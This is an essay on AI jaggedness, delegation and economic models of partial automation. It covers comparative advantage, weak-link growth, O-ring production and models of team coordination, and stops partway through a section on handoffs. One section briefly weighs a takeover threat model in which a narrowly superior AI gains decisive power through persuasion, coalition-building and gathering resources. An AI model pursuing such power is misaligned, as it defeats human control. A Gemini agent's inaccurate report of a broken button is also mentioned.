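# Can AI systems outcompete humans in many domains without being good at everything, by handing subtasks to other systems?

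## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly everything a person can do, or at least all of the mental work. Many forecasts assume that AI will start to transform the economy or shift power when AGI arrives. The opposing view is that these effects don't require AGI. A system that beats people in many domains but fails in others could still outcompete them, provided that a person, a tool or another AI system handles the tasks it fails at. Companies already work this way, as when a chief executive who cannot repair the office lift calls someone who can.

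Today's AI is uneven. In *The Shape of AI* (2025), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, described models that were superhuman at differential diagnosis (telling apart diseases with similar symptoms) but bad at running a vending machine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites 2026 figures showing that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for this unevenness relative to the human pattern of abilities. A jagged system has narrow superiority when it is better or cheaper than skilled people at some tasks but worse at others. "Narrow" is slightly misleading, because those tasks may span many domains.

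### Three strengths of the claim

In its weakest form, the claim is that for many individual tasks, whoever needs the work done would choose an AI system over a skilled person after weighing price, speed and quality. A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan, while a job combines many tasks. An AI system can therefore outcompete people at some of the tasks in a job but not at the job as a whole. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) gives the example of radiologists, whose full range of work cannot currently be automated.

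The stronger, economic claim is that AI transforms the whole economy by outcompeting humans at many tasks. The obstacle is the weak link, an essential task that limits the output of the whole process when it is done poorly or slowly. The weak link need not be a task that AI does badly. Mollick points out that even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the drugs would still have to wait for clinical trials with human patients and for the regulator's review.

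The strongest claim is the strategic one, that narrow superiority gives an AI system, or whoever runs it, decisive power over everyone else. The essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues for a version of it. On this view, the skill that matters is real-world strategy, which means predicting and persuading people, building coalitions, and gathering resources over years. An AI system that is bad at solving Rubik's Cubes can pay or persuade a person to solve them.

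The task claim could hold without the economic or strategic claim. The economic claim could also hold without the strategic one, if AI did most office work but belonged to so many owners that none could dominate. AI could become strategically dangerous before it transforms the economy. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sudden jump in AI's ability to find software flaws, which could compromise power grids or banks before defences catch up.

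### Why "human-level" is a poor threshold

Asking when AI will reach human level doesn't settle the three claims, because systems with the same average ability can have very different strengths. Suppose one system performs each of ten equally important tasks as well as an average worker, while another is far better than any worker at five of them and useless at the other five. A suitable scoring rule would give both the same average, but an employer would use them in completely different ways.

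In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that every scoring rule has this problem. To rank an uneven system on a single scale, someone has to list the kinds of task, weight each one, and choose how heavily to penalize total failure. A different list with different weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different answer. They also say the standard shifts, since people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it.

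It is also unclear whose level "human-level intelligence" refers to. *Taboo human level intelligence* observes that if it means being best at everything, no human has it. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* makes a similar complaint about "anything a human can do", which sounds like an ordinary standard but includes everything Einstein could do.

Breadth still matters. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a system's general ability as a floor from which spikes of special ability rise. They think high spikes could transform society long before the floor reaches AGI. But they expect little effect from a system whose floor is very low, because it probably needs some minimum of memory or planning before brilliance at mathematics makes much difference. Nobody has yet shown how high the floor must be. So the useful question is which abilities a given outcome needs,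 and how good each has to be.

### Comparative advantage, with numbers

People who expect human work to survive AI often appeal to comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo formalised in 1817, as Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* recounts. A worker has an absolute advantage at a task if they do it better than someone else, and a comparative advantage if their opportunity cost, the other work they give up to do it, is lower. So a person can be worse than an AI at everything and still have a comparative advantage at something.

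Suppose that an AI system and a human analyst can both draft reports and check them for errors.

| Worker | Drafts per hour | Checks per hour | Drafts given up per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Analyst | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The AI system is faster at both tasks, but the analyst has the comparative advantage at checking. The AI system could write ten drafts in the time it needs for one check, while the analyst could write only one in the time she needs. Suppose the firm needs 12 checks in an eight-hour day. Alone, the AI system would spend two hours checking and six hours drafting, and would produce 360 drafts. If the analyst spends six hours doing the checks, the AI system can draft all day and produce 480. The analyst's work adds 120 drafts, or 20 for each hour.

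That gain also caps the analyst's pay. Suppose the firm can rent the AI system for as many hours as it likes at $60 an hour. A check by the system then costs $10, so an analyst who does two checks an hour can earn at most $20 an hour. If the rental price falls to $6 an hour, a check costs $1 and the analyst can earn at most $2 an hour. The table has not changed, so the analyst still has the comparative advantage at checking and the firm will still offer the work, but the pay is too low to live on.

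Cheap AI would also make many goods cheaper, so $2 might buy more than it does now. Whether it would buy enough depends on things AI cannot make more of, such as land. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) considers a more extreme case than narrow superiority, in which AI can replace people in every task. Its author thinks faster innovation could keep wages up for many years, but gives a personal guess of a 1 in 3 chance that they fall below subsistence within 20 years. Regardless of that forecast, comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but not how much they gain. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* draws a comparison with horses, which people still keep, mostly for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

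Now suppose the AI system cannot check reports at all, and clients accept only checked ones. The firm can sell only two reports an hour for each analyst it employs, however many drafts the AI system writes, and it would need 30 analysts to keep up with one AI system. The system's rental price no longer caps the analysts' pay, which depends instead on what clients will spend and how many other people can check reports. An outright inability therefore protects human workers better than a comparative disadvantage does, but it also limits output for the same reason. How much it limits output depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution.

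Morris and colleagues expect a similar pattern across the economy. They hypothesize that very jagged systems will tend to complement human labour, while smoother ones may have little effect until they become cheap enough, and then replace people quickly.

The textbook example also treats each task as independent. In real work, a person who takes over partway through an automated sequence has to work out what has been done so far and pass the result on. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves, within its model, that the cheapest arrangement can give a step to AI however large a person's advantage at that step, depending on the costs of the neighbouring steps.

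### What to do about a weakness

There are three ways to deal with a weakness in an AI system: improve the system, leave the task to people, or delegate the task to another system. Delegating means handing over the task with instructions and some authority.

AI systems can improve abruptly. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds back a whole technology and so attracts everyone's effort. Mathematics was such a problem for language models, and they improved rapidly once it had become an obvious barrier. Other gaps may close more slowly. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025), Helen Toner, of a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains that developers can train a model hard on code or mathematics because a computer can check the answers, whereas it may take years to learn whether a business strategy worked. She adds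 that some work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, and describes a colleague who manages research grants and has to know which official documents are out of date and whom to call for an exception.

Leaving people the subtasks that an AI system can't do can work very well if those subtasks are a small part of the work. One team used the model GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive surveys of medical evidence. According to Mollick, this took two days and replaced about twelve years of human work. The model could not open supplementary files or write to researchers for unpublished data, so an expert still had to handle those cases, but they were a small part of the work. Toner expects such human-AI combinations to last for quite a long time.

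Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, from late 2025, is an example of delegation. In it, a language model looks up information and directs a separate image model. Earlier chatbots had to write computer code to make presentation slides, and the slides were dull. With a good image model, Google's software could draw each slide as a picture.

Delegation, unlike the other remedies, works only if the system recognises that it needs help. In an online experiment that Toner describes, Google's Gemini model was running a web shop and reported that the publish button did not respond, when in fact Gemini was not clicking it properly. A system that misjudges its own weakness like this will hand over the wrong task, or none. People make the same kind of mistake about AI. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* summarises an early study of highly skilled workers, in which AI improved performance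 by as much as 40% on tasks within its abilities. On a task outside them, workers who used it did 19 percentage points worse on average. Morris and colleagues suggest publishing each model's strengths and weaknesses in a form that other software can read, so that an agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps) can pick the right helper.

### Are people generalists?

Goldfeder, Wyder, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that humans can't do everything, although the demand for an AI that can do everything assumes they can. They argue that evolution fitted humans for survival in the physical world, and that people seem general only because they judge by a list of human tasks. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player in history, but it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.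 Humans are still quite useful despite these limits, so an AI system can be powerful without being general.

They then argue that generality is the wrong goal for engineers too. A system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows, and training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because it was built for one problem. They conclude that developers should build the best specialists they can and, where necessary, combine them into larger systems that delegate subtasks to them.

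The part about humans is more convincing than the part about engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning method does best on every possible problem. But almost all possible problems are ones nobody will ever pose, so the theorem does not rule out one system that leads on all the tasks people pay for. They also count a large model as specialised if it routes different questions to different internal parts, so a successful generalist would hardly be evidence against their claim.

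The obvious reply is that people learn new tasks quickly. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly* (2025) reports a related argument that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in a public dispute with LeCun. Hassabis said that a brain with enough time, memory and data can in principle learn anything computable, and that creatures that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent chess and the 747. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory and master only a small fraction of what is possible. That is true, but it doesn't address how quickly people learn, and on this they largely agree with their critics, crediting humans with an incredible ability to adapt. In place of AGI, they propose aiming for a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people do, as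 well as at useful tasks beyond human reach, and they would measure it by how fast it learns. This standard is still demanding, because the system must be able to become good at any of these tasks even if it is never good at all of them at once.

If an AI system has a fixed weakness, such as arithmetic, a developer can set it up once to hand those subtasks to another system. Slow learning is harder to compensate for this way, because every new task brings a new gap in ability that someone has to notice and fill. A team of specialised AI systems would therefore need at least one quick learner, or a person in that role.

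### Which evidence bears on which claim

The task claim is the easiest to test. Researchers can give AI systems and skilled people the same work and compare quality, time and cost. They can also look at which one customers pay for.

Such results are weak evidence about the economic claim, since a firm may produce thirty times as many drafts and sell no more reports. Testing that claim requires models of how tasks combine, together with field data on finished output from whole firms and industries. Experiments on delegation also help if they compare a system that delegates with the same system working alone. Splitting a task, explaining the parts, checking the results and combining them takes time and money and introduces errors, and this coordination overhead can cancel the gain from delegating.

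There is no direct evidence for the strategic claim, because no AI system has held decisive power. We have only arguments about which abilities would be enough, tests of individual abilities, and reports of what agents have done with money, tools or access. It also matters who the opponent is. A commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* objected that the first strategically gifted AI agents would face people who use plenty of AI themselves. The author replied that the standard was always the best groups of humans, acting with real resources. By either standard, out-arguing or out-planning one unaided person in a test is far from enough to establish the claim.

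Expert forecasts relate to all three claims, but they are evidence of what informed people believe, and the answers may depend on how much the AI described in the question must be able to do.

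## How much output grows when only some tasks are automated

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) model how much weak links hold back a partly automated economy. They fit the model to American data and call their numbers preliminary.

In the model, output requires a fixed list of tasks. People or machines can do each one, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and processes ten invoices an hour, so each invoice costs $3. Software that costs $60 an hour replaces the clerk once it can process more than 20 invoices an hour. If the clerk's wage rises to $40, that threshold falls to 15.

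"Machine" here means any kind of capital, from a combine harvester to a language model. The result therefore depends only on how many tasks machines can do between them, not on how the tasks are divided among them, so several narrow systems could in principle have the same effect as one general system. The model leaves out the cost of passing work from one system to the next.

### Why the scarcest task caps output

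The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), determines how the tasks combine. Leaving aside the weights that make some tasks more important than others, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, as follows:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …

Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below one, which makes the exponents on the tasks negative. If σ is one half, the exponent is −1 and the equation becomes much simpler:

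1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …

If machines can do the first task without limit, 1/Y₁ falls to zero, but all the other terms remain. If every task except one becomes unlimited, total output equals the output of the remaining task, so any single task can limit total output. If σ were one or more, a single unlimited task would make total output infinite, which is one reason to think σ is below one.

The same equation shows how much output grows when a group of tasks becomes unlimited. When σ is one half, each task's share of total spending equals its share of the sum on the right-hand side. Removing tasks with a share s of spending from the sum leaves 1−s of it, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). For other values of σ, the factor is 1/(1−s) raised to the power σ/(1−σ). The table gives the factor for four values of s, assuming the output of all other tasks stays the same.

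| Share of spending on the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited free software would therefore make the country about 2% richer if σ is 0.5, and less than 1% richer if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider a far more powerful AI that does all the work people now do at a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP. If σ is 0.3, unlimited amounts of that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

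Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. In the middle column, automating the first half of the economy doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies it by ten. An AI system could be superhuman at half of all paid work and still no more than double output if nothing else changed.

### What happens when freed workers move

Output would probably grow further because the people who used to do the automated tasks could do other work. Suppose that 100 workers split their time equally between two tasks, that each worker produces one unit, and that σ is one half. Each task yields 50 units, and total output is 25 by the formula. If a machine can then do an unlimited amount of the first task, output doubles to 50. If the 50 freed workers join the others on the second task, output rises to 100, four times the original level.

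When people originally did all the tasks, moving the freed workers to the remaining tasks multiplies output by a further 1/(1−s), because each remaining task gets that many times more labour. With σ at one half, automating 2%, 50%, 90% and 99% of the work multiplies output in total by 1.04, 4, 100 and 10,000. In the example of computer work, if half of all workers lost their jobs to AI and moved to the jobs that remained, doubling the labour there, GDP would grow by about 48% instead of less than a fifth.

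These larger numbers are upper limits. Output would grow that much only if former programmers and accountants were as good at nursing and wiring as the people who already do those jobs, and if adding workers sped up the remaining tasks. More workers would not speed up a clinical trial that must follow its patients for five years.

### How much automation contributed to past growth

To apply the model to the past, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines were doing in each decade, which no statistical agency collects. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task at intervals of about a decade. The estimated average for American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over a little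 under 2% of the tasks that people were still doing.

Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". They also assume that firms tend to automate tasks where human labour is expensive. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, which says that tasks people find hard, such as solving complex mathematical problems, are often easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are easy for people but hard for machines.

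Combined with official data, these estimates imply that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Switching a task from a person to a machine doesn't raise productivity at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes in later years, as the machine keeps improving and the person would not have. An AI system that is only slightly cheaper than people at a task therefore has little effect at first.

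They then calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines and people kept improving at their actual rates. Productivity growth, meaning growth in output that added labour and capital don't explain, would have been at least 87% lower between 1950 and 2023. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did in 1950, but the tasks that people still did would have limited output. On this account, past growth came mostly from machines taking on more tasks.

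The 87% figure depends heavily on σ. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation matters even more. If the true pace was half that estimate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that automation contributed much at all. The numbers have also changed between drafts. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a seminar that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, reports the gap as 5 points.

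### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti model future automation as a feedback loop. Part of each year's output funds research, research improves the machines, and the better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks.

In their first simulation, machines keep improving as fast as private business has since 1950. Annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than with constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy can have infinite income, so that date is better read as the point where the model breaks down after decades of extraordinary growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*,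 slides for a talk in May, Jones (2026) raised the fast scenario's growth rate to 13% by 2040. He also warned that weak links slow the benefits of AI but not its harms.

In one version of each simulation, people keep 3% of tasks forever. Growth then never explodes, and it eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If automation continues at its historical pace, however, this version is indistinguishable for 75 years from one in which machines eventually do everything. Whether some tasks will always need a person therefore affects growth only in the very long run, unless automation is much faster than it has been.

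### When quality multiplies

Jones and Tonetti count how much of each task gets done, but in many jobs how well it is done matters more. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production in which the qualities of all the tasks are multiplied together. He called it the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product takes ten steps and each goes right 95% of the time, only about 60% of the products are good. Machines that did nine of the steps perfectly would raise this to 95%, but every product would still be worthless if the tenth step always went wrong.

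*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to a worker with limited time who can hand some tasks to machines. Imas goes through the model step by step in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* The worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time it gets. Without machines, each task gets h/n hours. If machines take over k tasks, each remaining task gets h/(n−k) hours.

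Suppose the worker has eight hours and four tasks, and that quality equals hours. Working alone, she spends two hours on each task, and output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If machines do two of the tasks at the same quality of 2, she can spend four hours on each of the others, and output is 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the machines' quality were only 1, half of hers when working alone, output would still be 16. In this model, an AI system can be worth using even for a task it does worse than she does, because it frees her time for the rest.

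In this model, a firm cannot decide whether to automate one task without considering the others. With machines of quality 2, the first raises output from 16 to about 38, the second raises it to 64, and a third adds nothing. If each machine costs 23 units to rent, renting one is not worthwhile but renting two is. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may suddenly automate several tasks at once even when the machines improve smoothly.

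Labour income can rise under partial automation, because output now depends more on the tasks the person still does. Gans and Goldfarb therefore think that indices which add up the share of a job's tasks exposed to AI overstate job losses. Jones gives the example of radiologists, who are more numerous and earn more today than in 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised against training any more of them.

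The worked example overstates the gain because it assumes that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. A radiologist who looks at a scan for eight hours will not read it four times as well as one who looks for two. Higher output per worker also doesn't guarantee jobs. Imas describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker can then make ten a day but customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker.

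The effects of automation also depend on which tasks are automated. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains that if a machine takes over the most expert part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise while wages fall. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, report that wages and employment moved in opposite directions for accounting clerks and inventory clerks.

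The protection people get from their remaining tasks can also end abruptly. A firm gains most from automating the last human task in a job, because only then can it stop paying the worker's wage. A commenter on Imas's article inferred that such workers would become more and more valuable and then suddenly stop being valuable. Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* describes the same reversal across the whole economy, where people and machines are complements while some steps of a task still need a person and become substitutes once none do.

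### Is the elasticity really so low?

Nobody can directly observe σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, because firms don't record output task by task. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. One review of these studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, and recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Part of that substitution happens when firms give more tasks to machines, so σ should be lower than these estimates.

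They also cite computers as an example. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. This should happen when a product becomes abundant but the tasks around it don't.

This is decent evidence about past machines, but AI may differ from them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that estimates from more than 40 years of data will hold as AI improves. *AI and Scale* (2026) gives one reason an elasticity might change. In its model, a firm must pay a fixed cost to train an AI system before using it, and the elasticity between labour and AI falls from above one to below one as automation spreads, so AI replaces people easily at first and less easily later. This elasticity is between people and AI, while σ is between tasks, so the result doesn't refute a σ of 0.3. But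 it does suggest that early experience with AI could be a poor guide to how much the weak links will limit output later.

### Can firms work around a weak link?

The model's list of tasks never changes. Jones and Tonetti treat a new way of working as a better way to do an existing task, as when farmers went from tilling the soil by hand to using an ox and later a tractor. But firms can also drop a task altogether. An online shop, for example, doesn't need anyone to arrange a window display. If AI makes it cheap to redesign products and processes so that they require fewer tasks, some weak links will disappear without anyone automating them.

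Coey makes a related objection about research. In the model, one common stock of ideas improves all machines in fixed proportions, but companies have strong reasons to work on whichever task is holding them back. Farboodi, Koh and Xia study a version of this in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where machines learn from data and some tasks have little of it. When the tasks are complements, more capital goes to those short of data, which partly makes up for the shortage, and the machines' productivity at the next task to be automated keeps pace with the rest.

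Firms can also reorganise jobs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* found that the gain from AI depends on whether the steps it can do are next to each other, so putting those steps together may be worth more than automating another one. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that an AI system can lead firms to reorganise jobs even if it automates nothing and only reduces the context lost when work passes between workers.

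All this suggests that assuming a fixed list of tasks makes weak links look more permanent than they are. How much faster growth would be if the list could change is unknown. Coey admits that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to model.

### Is the assumed pace too slow?

In a July 2026 blog post, Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model's structure but rejects its timetable, expecting growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The main reason for the difference is that Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. The post also notes that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that learn many kinds of task.

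Coey suggests that digital workers could also speed up growth. In software, AI is starting to resemble a digital worker, and companies can add more of these workers by investing in them. The model doesn't include digital workers, and its people improve by only 0.5% a year while their number grows by 1%. A large supply of digital workers could relieve the human scarcity that slows growth in both simulations. Coey adds that improvements in AI might feed back into AI research faster than into research in general. The model can't represent this because it treats all ideas alike.

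Bayesian Investor is only partly right that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. If energy became the scarcest input, a low σ would make it limit output just as tightly as a human task does. But machines can build power stations, so the energy limit could rise much faster than one set by human skill.

The two sides also disagree about which tasks are essential. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and helping a confused dementia patient through the night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and thinks that the others, perhaps including dementia care, don't matter for industrial expansion. That may be true of the capacity to build factories and robots, but it is less true of GDP, because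 people spend a growing share of their income on whatever remains scarce as machine-made goods get cheaper.

### Which inputs decide the answer

Jones and Tonetti sum up the feedback from automation to research and back in a single number, Φ (phi). In their baseline case, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth explodes if Φ is above one. They give an approximate formula:

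Φ ≈ (rate at which people improve + automation rate/(1−σ)) / initial growth of output

People improve at 0.5% a year, and output initially grows at 3%, including population growth. When σ is 0.3, Φ is about 1 at the historical automation rate of 1.7% and about 2 at the computer industry's rate of 4%.

The formula also helps compare the two main disputes, over the automation rate and over σ. If the automation rate stays at 1.7% and σ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, Φ is 1.3. Growth would then explode in theory, but by another of their rough formulas this would take more than 160 years, compared with 23 years in the fast scenario. σ would have to be about 0.7, at the top of the published range, to matter as much as the faster automation rate. So unless those published estimates are badly wrong for AI, how fast machines take over the remaining tasks matters more than the exact elasticity.

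However, growth far short of explosive would still transform an economy. Suppose that machines did 95% of all work, measured by cost, in unlimited amounts and never learned to do the other 5%. With σ at 0.3, output would still be 3.6 times as high, even if none of the people they replaced found other work. At 2% annual growth, that increase would take about 65 years.

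## Who does which part: models of teams and handoffs

Jones and Tonetti's growth model leaves out the cost of passing work between systems. Three recent papers model these handoffs directly. They reach different conclusions about what an organisation should do about a system's weak spot, because each focuses on a different cost of working together.

### Why a pair can beat a better individual

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, describe every worker, human or AI, by a skill level at each kind of task. In their main example, firms need both coding and writing. A coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. A worker's overall score, which they call competence, is the harmonic mean of the two skills:

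score = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

The coder alone scores 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does the writer. The harmonic mean corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one half, so the weaker skill limits the score. If the two form a team, its skills are the averages of theirs, 5 and 5, and it scores 5, nearly triple what either scores alone, though neither has learned anything.

The table adds three AI teams that are not in the paper, as an illustration.

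| Team | Coding | Writing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Coder and writer | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| General AI, any number of copies | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AI coder, any number of copies | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| AI coder and AI writer | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The general AI beats each person individually but loses to the two of them working together. Adding more copies of it doesn't help, because every copy has the same weaknesses. The two specialised AI systems together do as well as the human pair and beat the general AI, although the general AI would easily beat either of them alone.

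Averaging probably understates what delegation can achieve, because it describes a team in which both people spend half the day on each task. If the coder coded all day and the writer wrote all day, the pair would score 9 on the same scale.

### Coordination as a separate ability

Bigger teams can divide work more finely, but each member then has more colleagues to keep track of. Imas, Koh and Legg therefore give every worker a second kind of ability, coordination, which determines how well output holds up as a firm grows. In the example, a firm with m workers and average coordination c produces:

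output per worker = score × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The second factor is the gain from dividing the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The third is the loss from having more colleagues, which keeps growing as long as coordination, c, is below one. Output per worker is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1−c) − 1 workers, which is 6 if c is 0.75, about 17 if it is 0.9, and 174 if it is 0.99. Higher competence raises output at every size but doesn't change the best size.

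In a large firm, total output grows roughly as the number of workers raised to the power c, where c is the firm's coordination. Doubling a firm with a coordination of 0.6 therefore multiplies its output by only about 1.5. Above the threshold of one, doubling the firm more than doubles its output, so a larger firm always beats a smaller one and only demand limits its size.

Human firms stay below the threshold because attention is limited, information gets lost in handoffs, and people have their own interests. Copies of one AI model might exceed it, since they can pass on their entire working state and pursue the same goal. Today's AI teams are well below it. Imas and colleagues cite estimates of 0.48 to 0.68, though these leave out the value of finishing sooner.

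A worker who is bad at every task can still be valuable by coordinating others. The example economy has six coders and six writers, all with a coordination of 0.75, and two coordinators with a skill of 1 in each task but a coordination of 0.97. A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70, less than anyone else. With one coordinator on each team, the best team size rises from six to seven, total output rises from 165 to 182, and each coordinator earns 2.41. An AI orchestrator, the agent that splits up a task and combines the results, could likewise be valuable without being the best at any part of it.

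### Four kinds of AI and what people earn

Imas and colleagues then let firms rent any number of copies of one AI system for 1 each. A person who doesn't work gets 0.25. There are two markets, a very large one and a small one in which demand soon runs out. The results depend on whether the AI is better at the tasks than the best people and whether its coordination exceeds 1.

| Kind of AI | Task skills | Coordination | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
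|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | earn 4.15 | earn 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | human average | human average | earn 2.90 | earn 1.30 |
| Supercompetent | above every person | below one | earn 0.39 | earn 0.48 |
| Supercooperative | not above the best people at every task | above one | all work, in the small market | some are unemployed |
| Superintelligent | above every person | above one and above every person | work in the small market | unemployed |

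With minimal AGI, all fourteen people keep their jobs because teams of people with complementary skills still outperform teams of AI copies. The workers' pay falls because the AI copies add output, which lowers its price. By the model's formulas, each copy produces about 5 units, so competition pushes the price from 0.30 to about 0.20. At that price, the coders' and writers' lower pay buys about as much of the product as before, while the coordinators' pay buys about a fifth less.

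Supercompetent AI reverses the ranking of human skills. Coordinators earn more than coders and writers because they can raise the output of highly productive AI copies. They lose this advantage once AI is superintelligent and coordinates better than they do. A single giant AI firm then supplies the large market, while coders and writers keep working in the small one, where demand is too limited for the giant's scale to pay off. Imas and colleagues consider only AI that has just passed the superintelligence threshold, and not what happens to employment if it improves further.

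Every AI copy in these four cases has the same skills. Suppose firms could instead rent an AI coder and an AI writer with the same skills and coordination as the human ones, each at a price of 1. A human coder or writer would then earn 1, the AI's rental price, compared with 2.90 under minimal AGI. In this example, two narrow systems would reduce specialists' pay much more than one general system of average human ability.

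### Gradual and sudden displacement

People can lose their jobs because their firm replaces some of its workers or because AI firms undercut a human firm. Imas and colleagues simulate both cases, raising the pay available outside work to 1.

In one simulation, a firm employs both people and AI, and the AI's coordination is fixed at 0.96. As the AI's task skills rise from 3 to about 3.3, the firm gradually cuts its coders and writers from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker).

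In the other, the AI has task skills of 4 and 4, like the general AI in the first table, and only its coordination improves. All twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until its coordination reaches about 0.85, when they all lose them at once. The AI still scores lower than the human teams then, 4 against 5, but it works in teams of about eleven instead of six, so each copy produces about 13.8 units, as much as each person does. By the same formula, an AI with a coordination of 0.6, which is within the range of current estimates, would need task skills of about 6.4 to catch up.

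In general, displacement is gradual when the most productive firms mix people and AI, and sudden when those firms use only people or only AI. Forecasters who tracked only task benchmarks would miss the sudden kind, because the AI's task skills don't change in the second simulation.

The numbers are invented. Imas and colleagues call their formula for team size "a little 'ad hoc'" and present the results as scenarios, not forecasts. They also expect regulation, competition between AI providers and limited computing capacity to stop any one firm from growing indefinitely.

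### Can a helper use a half-finished answer?

In these teams, skills blend automatically, so the writer's skill makes up for the coder's weakness. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) studies when that actually happens. The model described here is from the paper's substantial July 2026 revision.

To solve each problem, a worker needs enough of two kinds of knowledge. Suppose a report requires statistics and local law, and the AI system knows more statistics than the person but less law. Nobody can tell in advance how hard a problem will be, so the AI tries every problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to the person.

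What happens next depends on how the person can help. She may have to solve the whole problem herself, which requires knowing enough statistics and enough law, or she may be able to take the AI's statistics and add the missing legal part.

Let F(k) be the share of problems that a worker with knowledge k can solve alone, h the person's knowledge and a the AI's. The share that they solve between them is:

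- full solutions only: F(h) + F(a) − F(min(h, a))
- missing parts: F(max(h, a))

For each kind of knowledge, "min" takes the lower of the two levels and "max" takes the higher. The subtraction in the first formula avoids double-counting the problems that both can solve.

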